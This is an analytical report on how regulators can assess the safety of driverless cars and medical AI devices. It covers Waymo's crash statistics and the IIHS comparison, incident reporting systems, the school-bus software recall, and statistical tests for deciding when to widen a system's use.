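Suppose the engineers think there is a 90% chance that their car is ten times safer than human drivers and a 10% chance that it is only as safe as they are. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it is only as safe falls to 4%. If they had started at 50% for each, it would fall only to 27%. Earlier evidence can therefore save a lot of test driving, but only if it justifies the engineers' initial confidence.

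### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

A car slightly safer than human drivers would probably fail the 275-million-mile test. With a death rate 20% below the human one, it would average 2.4 deaths over that distance and have a 9% chance of none.

The regulator could allow some deaths and compare the totals, but the totals would be close. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer car about 43. Luck alone typically moves a count of 43 by six or seven in either direction, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. Even after 5 billion miles, the safer car would have only an even chance of proving itself. Kalra and Paddock give a formula for raising that chance to 80%:

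miles = *a* × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*h* − *a*)]²

Here *h* is the human death rate per mile and *a* is the car's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of success at 80%. Showing a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance. Showing a 10% improvement takes 51 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion.

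Showing a large improvement takes far fewer miles than showing a small one. If a regulator allowed up to two deaths in 578 million miles, a car no safer than human drivers would pass 5% of the time, while a car 80% safer would pass 87% of the time.

The death rate for human drivers also changes during a long test. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through test driving alone before the public began to use them. They recommended simulations, pilot schemes and rules designed to change as evidence came in.

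### Waymo's record so far

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crashes with police-reported crashes in the areas where it operates. The mileage totals 271.3 million, with 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
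|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| An airbag in the Waymo car | 13 | 287 | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% | −92% to −98% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |

The crash totals are approximate because they come from Waymo's rounded rates and percentages. The intervals are based on those totals and assume the human rate is known exactly, so they account for chance variation but not for errors in the comparison. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

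More driving has narrowed the intervals. After 71.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in 34 crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, 71% fewer than human drivers would have had. The interval for that reduction ran from 59% to 80%, about two and a half times as wide as it is now.

### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in four cities.

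Companies had to report much smaller collisions than drivers normally report to the police. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and well-known brands. They answered at least "maybe" for only 159 of 736 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate (interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%). Seven more Waymo crashes had an unknown injury level. If all crashes of unknown severity, both Waymo and human, were counted as injury crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 75%.

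The two comparisons agree on the overall reduction in injury crashes, but they use very different human rates.

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's figure | The same, IIHS figure | Waymo's estimate of the reduction | IIHS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 81% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 77% |
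| All areas studied | 3.77 | 1.49 | 82% | 81% |

Waymo's crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is five times the IIHS one. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes, and it adds an estimate of the injuries that people never report. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban region, including Oakland, and added nothing for unreported crashes, but they left out Waymo's most minor crashes. Each method is reasonable on its own, but mixing them would distort the comparison. Dividing Waymo's own San Francisco rate by the IIHS human rate would turn a 90% reduction into a 47% one.

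The IIHS results for single cities need careful reading because they can rest on very few crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) features the one bad result in its headline. Austin's crash rate was about 3% above the human rate, but it was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could have been as low as an eighth of the human rate or nearly four times as high.

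Insurance claims provide another check, because people often claim for damage that they never report to the police. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

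### Choices that could change the answer

Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It makes no such adjustment for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury, which people are more likely to report, so those comparisons may slightly understate its advantage.

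Both studies leave out motorways, but neither could match Waymo's driving with human driving by time of day, because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the all-day human rate is too low for a fair comparison, and Waymo's real advantage is larger than reported. If they do a smaller share, the advantage is smaller than reported.

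Waymo counts every crash in which its car was hit, whoever was to blame. Teoh and colleagues thought Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main cause of 10 of the 64 crashes they studied. It ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but it was hit from behind only 40% less often, and the uncertainty interval for that result includes no improvement. Leaving out crashes that were legally the other driver's fault would hide any tendency of Waymo's car to brake when following drivers don't expect it. It would also require someone to assign blame, and Waymo would have an interest in the answer.

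About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Crashes damaged only property 81% of the time when the Waymo car was empty, compared with 55% when it was occupied. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. That is a good answer, though empty cars also add traffic.

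A subtler problem is that Waymo pools the results of all its software versions. It has had about 46 airbag crashes in the 200 million miles since the 71.1-million-mile mark, half the earlier rate. Better software may explain this, or the cars may now drive on easier streets. Pooling can also hide a decline. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, so a version used for one month would cover about 17 million. If that version had twice the usual injury rate, the pooled rate would rise by only 6%. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes in 17 million miles, which is enough to judge a version separately, but only three or four would be serious, too few to judge it on those.

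Waymo's researchers wrote most of the studies of Waymo, and two of the IIHS researchers had earlier co-written a checklist for such research with some of them. But the papers that set out Waymo's method have passed peer review, and outsiders can download its data and repeat the calculations. A more serious weakness is that everyone, including IIHS, depends on Waymo for the mileage. No federal rule requires companies to report it, and according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), no other company provides the figures needed. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless crashes by Cruise that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies. This can show that an unusually large share of a company's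 crashes are of one kind, but not whether the company has too many crashes overall.

### Which drivers should set the standard?

All these figures compare Waymo with actual human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This comparison is right for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent today. But it sets a low standard for a machine that can't get drunk, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe".

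Showing that a driverless car is as safe as a sober driver takes more miles than showing it is as safe as the average driver. Alcohol plays a part in about 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. If drunk drivers account for few of the miles driven, the death rate for sober driving would be about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and driverless cars would have to drive about 470 million miles without a death to show that they match it. But nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk, so any rate for sober driving is partly a guess.

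The unit used to count crashes also matters. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Counting crashes gives one per 200 miles driven, while counting cars in crashes gives one per 100. A company's record counts its own cars, so comparing it with the first rate would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

### Deaths are still uncertain

The record is enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers on surface streets in the five areas where Waymo operates. The reduction is about 80%, and none of the disputed choices comes close to cancelling it. The record for the five areas combined also shows fewer serious injuries, but Atlanta alone has too little driving to show this. Waymo has had no serious crashes there, while human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. At the human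 rate, there would still be a 15% chance of no serious crashes.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful test of deaths, so it does not report them separately. On the surface streets in the IIHS study, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles per 100 million miles were in fatal crashes. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Any fatal Waymo crashes are among its three crashes with serious injury or death, provided that no police report is missing. If none of the three was fatal, the upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate. If all three were fatal, the upper bound is 2.9, above the human rate.

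Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the kinds of fatal crash that people have already had there.

### From one city to another, and to motorways and snow

When Waymo started in Atlanta, it had a long record in other cities, which turned out to be a good predictor of its record there. By its June 2026 update, it had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, with 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, according to Waymo (2026). At 8.6 million miles, the reductions were 87% and 92%.

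Waymo's results in some cities predicted its crash rate in others better than they predicted its advantage over human drivers. Its injury rate varies from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while its estimate of the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A regulator in a new city should therefore ask how often local drivers crash before relying on a percentage from elsewhere, because the car must crash less often to outperform safer drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020) estimates that fleets in California, the United States and China need only millions of miles to meet its test for fatal crashes, but that fleets in Sweden, where fatal crashes are already rare, would need 1.9 billion.

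A new city can check the prediction quickly. Human drivers in the parts of Atlanta that Waymo serves have about 6.4 injury crashes per million miles. If the city allowed no more than two injury crashes in the first million miles, a car as dangerous as those drivers would have less than a 5% chance of passing, and a car with Waymo's Atlanta rate would have about a 95% chance. That is forty times the 25,000 miles that California requires before a company widens a deployment to a new area, but Waymo's cars now drive a million miles in under two days across all its cities.

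Motorways are a bigger step. Waymo leaves them out of its results because it has driven few miles on them. In the IIHS sample, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, and none where the limit was above 45. Motorways have fewer pedestrians and junctions, but a car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy of one at 25. They also have hazards that are rare on city streets. In June 2026 Carscoops reported on a Waymo recall under the headline "Waymo's Self-Driving Brain Can't Spot A Closed Freeway".

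The record contains no evidence about how safely the cars drive in snow, because none of Waymo's five areas gets much of it. Another 271 million miles in the same places would not provide any.

### The cost of waiting

People keep dying in ordinary crashes while regulators wait for better evidence. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study, Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate how many deaths this delay would cause. They compared allowing driverless cars once the cars were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that their model covered 500 combinations of assumptions about when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly they improve.

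The earlier start saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of these cases, and in the long term in all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

Much of the argument depends on cars improving faster once they are on the road. Suppose there are 35,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars take over a tenth of all driving. If they are 10% safer, they save 350 lives a year, or 3,500 in a decade. If they are 90% safer, they save 3,150 every year. A decade of early use would roughly double its benefit if it brought the 90% safer car forward by thirteen months. A public backlash that delayed that car by thirteen months would cancel the benefit.

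Such a backlash is a realistic possibility. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes reduced public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged one in 2023. The Issues in Science and Technology article *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* argues that to earn public trust, driverless cars must at least match the safety people expect of conventional vehicles.

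The policy also requires a way to tell when a car is 10% safer. Showing this from deaths would take 51 billion miles by Kalra's earlier formula, or about 250 years at Waymo's present pace. A regulator would have to rely on injuries, which would still take about 700 million miles, and hope that deaths followed the same pattern. This is hardly a problem for injuries on Waymo's present streets, because its advantage is so large, but it remains one for companies whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers or whose mileage is secret.

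Another objection is that the people a driverless taxi might hit, unlike its passengers, have no say in taking the risk. A policy could reduce total deaths while killing pedestrians who would otherwise have lived. Human drivers also endanger people who never agreed to it. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless while accepting deaths caused by people. Still, a regulator can ask for separate figures on pedestrians and cyclists, and refuse to let a lower total make up for a higher death rate among them.

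Starting small also limits the harm to others while the evidence is gathered. Suppose a new company's cars in Atlanta turned out to be twice as dangerous as human drivers. Under the limit of two injury crashes in the first million miles, the regulator would stop the cars at the third crash, which would come after about 230,000 miles on average. Human drivers would have had one or two injury crashes over the same distance.

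## What incident reports can tell a regulator

In the autumn of 2025, a software fault made some of Waymo's driverless cars drive past stopped school buses. The cars hit nobody, so the fault did not appear in the company's crash rate. Regulators learn about such faults from incident reports, which are records of failures, harms or near misses sent to a regulator or shared database. They can reveal a specific fault quickly, but are poor evidence of how often a system fails.

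### A fault that the crash rate missed

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that a news story prompted the investigation and that the agency had no manufacturer's report of the problem. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

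Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars had driven on while waiting for school buses. The cars are designed to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This feature had caused no such trouble until a software release in August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this between 25 September and 14 November. It installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and formally declared a recall in December.

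At two million miles a week, 12 citations in seven weeks is about one per 1.2 million miles, which is about how often Waymo's cars are in injury crashes. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, that would add one crash per 1.2 billion miles, or about six years of driving at Waymo's present pace, so the crash rate would barely change. When Waymo announced the recall, it also said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That figure could be correct even if the cars had a dangerous fault.

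### Four reporting systems

Whether a regulator hears about a fault depends on who must report and what counts as an incident. The table compares three mandatory reporting systems with a voluntary one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American aviation.

| System | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | For manufacturers, usually 30 days, or 5 if the danger requires urgent action | The FDA and the public |
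| NASA's aviation system | Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others, if they choose | Any safety concern | None, but 10 days to qualify for relief from penalties | NASA, and the public once NASA has removed names |
| NHTSA's crash order | Companies that the order names | Crashes with automated driving in use during the previous 30 seconds | 5 days for serious crashes; the middle of the next month for others | NHTSA and the public, apart from some confidential details |
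| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or less for deaths and some other cases | National authorities |

The FDA's rules cover some near misses. When a heart monitor fails to raise an alarm but a nurse notices in time, the manufacturer must still report the malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

By contrast, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers only crashes, including those in which a driverless car contributed to a collision between other vehicles. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). If the car had narrowly missed the child, the order would not have required a report, even if the software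 had made the same mistake.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three details from the public: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the description of what happened. NHTSA still sees these details, but outside researchers may not be able to tell which version failed, or whether it failed on the kind of road the company designed it for.

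NASA's aviation incident reporting system addresses people's reluctance to report their own mistakes to an agency that can punish them. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The reports can reveal confusing procedures or near misses that would otherwise stay hidden. A regulator cannot calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how many people chose not to report.

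### What counts as an AI incident?

Harm from an AI system's advice may be harder to recognise than a collision. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union to report serious incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act's definition, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, includes malfunctions that lead to harm "directly or indirectly".

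The word "indirectly" covers cases where a person acts on the AI's mistake, but its limits are unclear. Suppose an AI system labels an X-ray "normal", a doctor relies on that label, and the patient learns of a tumour a year later. The AI contributed to the delay, but it may be impossible to know whether earlier treatment would have helped, so companies might differ on whether to report the case.

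Medical devices also have their own reporting rules. For AI systems already subject to EU device law, the AI Act requires reports only of incidents that breach laws protecting fundamental rights (text published by activeMind.legal). A missed tumour would therefore normally be reported under the device rules. Discrimination by a tool against an ethnic group might have to be reported under the AI Act, but a doctor would struggle to detect it from a single patient.

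Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. If an AI system gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the system hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 patients with that score have the disease, something is wrong, and examining the cases one at a time wouldn't reveal it.

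The EU reporting duty is also largely untested. Article 73 is listed as starting on 2 August 2026, but the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so companies may have little to report before then. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office.

### How reports can double while the failure rate halves

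Suppose hospitals double their use of an X-ray system after an update that halves its rate of dangerous misses. Staff have also been trained to recognise and report its mistakes.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Rate of dangerous misses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Dangerous misses | 100 | 100 |
| Share that staff report | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 10 | 20 |

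A regulator that only counted reports would think the system had become twice as dangerous. Dividing by the number of readings would help, but the rate would be one report per 10,000 readings in both years, which would hide the improvement. To see that the failure rate had halved, the regulator would also need to know what share of misses staff reported in each year.

A random check would show roughly what share of misses staff report. If radiologists re-read a random tenth of the second year's X-rays and caught every miss, they would find about ten misses, two of which staff had already reported. This suggests that staff report about 20% of misses, although with only ten cases the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The check would also measure the failure rate directly, as 10 misses in 20,000 readings, or 1 in 2,000.

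Real crash data have the same problems. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, according to its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. NHTSA also warns there that a company whose cars automatically send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. This matters most for driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, whose makers may never hear about a crash.

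Some crashes appear more than once because companies file updates or two companies report the same collision. The 2025 order reduced this duplication, but it also changed which crashes companies must report. If another car hits a driverless one and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with no injury or other serious result, the company no longer has to report the crash. The number of reported crashes could therefore have fallen after June 2025 even if the cars had crashed just as often.

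### What reports reveal about medical AI

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to reports in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports, 91% of them about malfunctions. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 (63%). They also write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but in their own table even the four most-reported product types account for only 82%.

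A product may have many incident reports because it has many users or because its manufacturer reports conscientiously, so a large number does not prove that the product is bad. Some reports about the glucose meter involved user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A remote heart monitoring system had only two reports, but both described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

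The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 stated where the event happened, and about a third gave no date. Without a location, the FDA can't easily tell whether an AI system is failing everywhere or only at hospitals with a particular scanner. Two reports recorded deaths, but neither description attributed a death to the device.

Recalls provide firmer evidence of a fault, because a company has acknowledged that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) a total of 182 times. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error.

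Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for all devices that reach the market by the same route. This supports starting with a small number of patients, since fewer people would then be using a device when its early faults were found. The study counts a recall once for every device it covers, though, so one problem can appear several times.

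The study also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (interval 1.6 to 4.7). A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker support for this link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as whether the product included hardware, devices for which they could find no information about a study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with one, but the interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes no difference.

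Reports about how people used a device were more strongly linked to recalls. Devices with such reports were recalled at about 3.3 times the rate of others, though the uncertainty interval for that ratio (0.97 to 10.71) also just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Such problems might arise when a hospital uses a tool in a setting its maker did not intend, a particular concern when a regulator widens an AI system's permitted use.

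Ren and colleagues also searched safety notices from 18 European countries and found 686, of which 179 remained after they removed duplicates. Companies had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both the American reports and the European notices. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither. A report is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. The link between reports and recalls may also be weaker than the eight recalls suggest, because a manufacturer may issue a safety notice as part of a recall.

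The same caution applies to comparisons between AI and other devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for other devices. The lower rates could mean that AI devices are safer, or that their users are less likely to notice and report a mistake.

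### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo installed its fix, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was picking up children. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

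The original fault made cars move because their software classified them as being in the way. In January, the car moved after a person gave it the wrong answer. Fixing the first problem would not necessarily prevent the second, but a regulator who only counted violations would treat them alike.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. This is worrying, but the fix may still have had some effect, since the period after it was longer, Waymo's cars were driving more miles, and schools knew what to look for.

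*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. At the previous autumn's rate, driving four million miles a week would have led to about 14 citations a month. Even allowing for the summer holidays, several school months without a citation suggest a real improvement, provided that schools and police were still watching as closely, though not every violation leads to a citation.

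The most useful exposure figure here is the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus, which the company could estimate from its own data. If its cars had met 3,000 such buses since the last change to the software or to remote assistance, and had waited properly every time, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 1 in 1,000 encounters. The regulator could then compare that bound with the rate before the fix and with the rate for human drivers.

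### Which decisions reports can support

A single well-documented incident can justify a restriction, because the regulator needs to know only that a serious fault exists and roughly when it occurs. In 2025, Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The January incident suggests that a temporary restriction would have been wise. It could have kept cars off school-bus routes when children were travelling and allowed normal driving at other times.

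Waymo later limited its own service in this way. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reports that Waymo found its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. The following month, Waymo restricted motorway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). California's new rules let the DMV order such limits.

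A full pause makes more sense when nobody yet knows what triggers the fault, or when the regulator no longer trusts the company's account. Incident reports can also justify ordering a fix, but the regulator then needs to check that the fix works. To test a fix for the school-bus fault, Waymo could drive its cars past a parked bus on a closed track hundreds of times, with different lights, angles and traffic.

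Widening use requires more evidence than an absence of incident reports. If staff report only one dangerous miss in ten, 30,000 readings without a report support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of dangerous misses. If nobody knows what share staff report, the regulator cannot calculate a bound. The regulator therefore needs to know how many readings the system has made, an independent way of finding failures, such as random checks, and a failure rate for comparison.

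### When companies gain by staying silent

If reports can block expansion, a company has a reason to file fewer of them. It could interpret "malfunction" narrowly, discourage staff from raising problems, or describe only part of an incident, as the DMV said Cruise did. An honest company could then wait longer for permission than a secretive competitor with a more dangerous product.

Automatic logs reduce this problem. Waymo's monitoring identified the first known case of the school-bus fault, but the crash order did not require the company to report it to NHTSA. A regulator could require automatic reports of defined events, such as passing a bus with its stop sign out, and inspect a random sample of the underlying recordings. But if the software fails to recognise a school bus, it may not log the event as a violation. Evidence from outside the company, such as footage from the cameras on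 Austin's school buses, can reveal these unlogged violations.

People who report problems also need protection, because they notice things that systems aren't programmed to record. A remote assistant who realises an hour later that an answer was wrong, or an engineer who thinks a release is unsafe, should be able to report it without fear of dismissal. NASA's system offers a model for protecting individuals who make honest mistakes. It would be unwise to give the company the same immunity, because the regulator must still be able to restrict an unsafe product.

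Penalties for concealment have to be large enough to outweigh the gain. Under NHTSA's order, fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Hiding one crash for a year could cost a company about $10 million. But if it had only a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine would be about $1 million, which could be less than it would lose from a delayed expansion. The threat of losing its permit would be a stronger deterrent.

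The regulator can also reduce the incentive to hide failures by basing the decision to widen use on failures found through logs and random checks, whether or not the company reported them. A company that reported a fault promptly might still have to wait while it proved that its fix worked. If the regulator found a fault that the company had known about and not reported, the company could have to repeat the whole stage.

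## How to define stability and set the conditions for expansion

Regulators have mostly decided case by case what counts as a good enough record. The table compares six of the arrangements described so far.

| Case | Scope widened | Measure | Exposure | Threshold | Who measures | Step-back rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine airliners | Minutes from an airport | Engine shutdowns in flight | Usually 250,000 engine-hours | 0.05, 0.02 or 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours | Manufacturers and airlines, monitored by the FAA | At the FAA's discretion |
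| Delivery drones | From test flights to a certified design | Crashes, loss of control, leaving the permitted area | Flight hours, number unpublished | No failures | Manufacturer | No set failure rate |
| Insulin pumps | Age groups, then type 2 diabetes | Severe low blood sugar, ketoacidosis, glucose control | About 24 to 76 patient-years per trial | No maximum rate of severe harm | Company's trial investigators | No set failure rate |
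| Doctronic in Utah | Less physician review | Physicians' agreement with the AI | 250 filled prescriptions per medication group | None published | Physicians working for Doctronic | None automatic |
| Nolla in Utah | Less physician review | Agreement and missed "hard stops" | "Hundreds" of cases | 95% agreement, no missed hard stops | Two independent physicians | Automatic, after severe harm or a critical failure |
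| Driverless cars in California | No driver, then commercial use, then new areas | Collisions, system failures, stalls, hard braking | 50,000 test miles, or 25,000 for a new area | No maximum rate | Company, reporting to the DMV | At the DMV's discretion |

Only the airliner rules have published figures for both the maximum failure rate and the amount of operation needed to measure it, and even these don't account for chance variation. In most of these cases, the company that wants to expand also takes the measurements.

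### Four tests of stability

A system shows measured stability when its failure rate is low enough, and stays low over time and across the conditions of use. A regulator could check this with four tests and require the system to pass all of them:

- The upper bound on the failure rate is below a limit that the regulator set in advance.
- The failure rate shows no sign of getting worse.
- Results are acceptable in every important group of patients, places or conditions.
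- No severe failure remains unexplained.

The third test needs care, because demanding the full standard in every group would block almost any system. Suppose the regulator of the invented X-ray software wants no more than 1 dangerous miss in 1,000 readings, and requires 3,000 readings without one in each of ten patient groups. A system with a true rate of 1 dangerous miss in 10,000 readings in every group would pass all ten only 5% of the time.

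A looser limit for each group works better. If the regulator allows up to two misses in 1,900 readings per group, which bounds the miss rate at about 1 in 300, the same system has a 99% chance of passing in all ten groups. The groups together still supply 19,000 readings for the overall test. A group with too few patients can stay at the earlier stage while the others move on, as Utah now does with groups of medications. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates a separate failure probability for each situation in which safety-relevant machine learning software works.

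The fourth test is needed because a count gives every failure equal weight, even one that may reveal a fault across a whole fleet, as the Cruise crash did. Until engineers can explain such a failure, nobody knows which conditions to avoid or how to test a fix. The FAA is more lenient and doesn't require a fix if nobody can find the cause of an engine shutdown, but that is easier to justify when a second engine is still running.

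All four tests depend on records that show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by stepping in needlessly or by letting a dangerous manoeuvre through. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind. If the log recorded only "four errors", anywhere from none to all four could be dangerous. They show that even cautious use of such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The log they describe keeps the software version, inputs and driving conditions for each decision, so that someone can later judge what the right decision was.

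### Spotting a decline

Suppose radiologists check 10,000 readings a month and normally find five dangerous misses. If the true rate doubled to ten a month, how soon would anyone notice?

A twelve-month rolling average, such as the FAA's shutdown rate, would respond slowly. After three months at the higher rate, it would have risen by only 25%, and after six by 50%. An average over a shorter period would react faster but vary more by chance. Even at the normal rate, about one month in 31 would have ten or more misses.

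A control chart helps to separate a real change from this kind of noise. It plots each month's count against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed, commonly three standard deviations above the average, which here means an alarm at 12 misses. A stable system would trigger the alarm about once in 15 years, while a system whose miss rate had doubled would trigger it after a little over three months on average.

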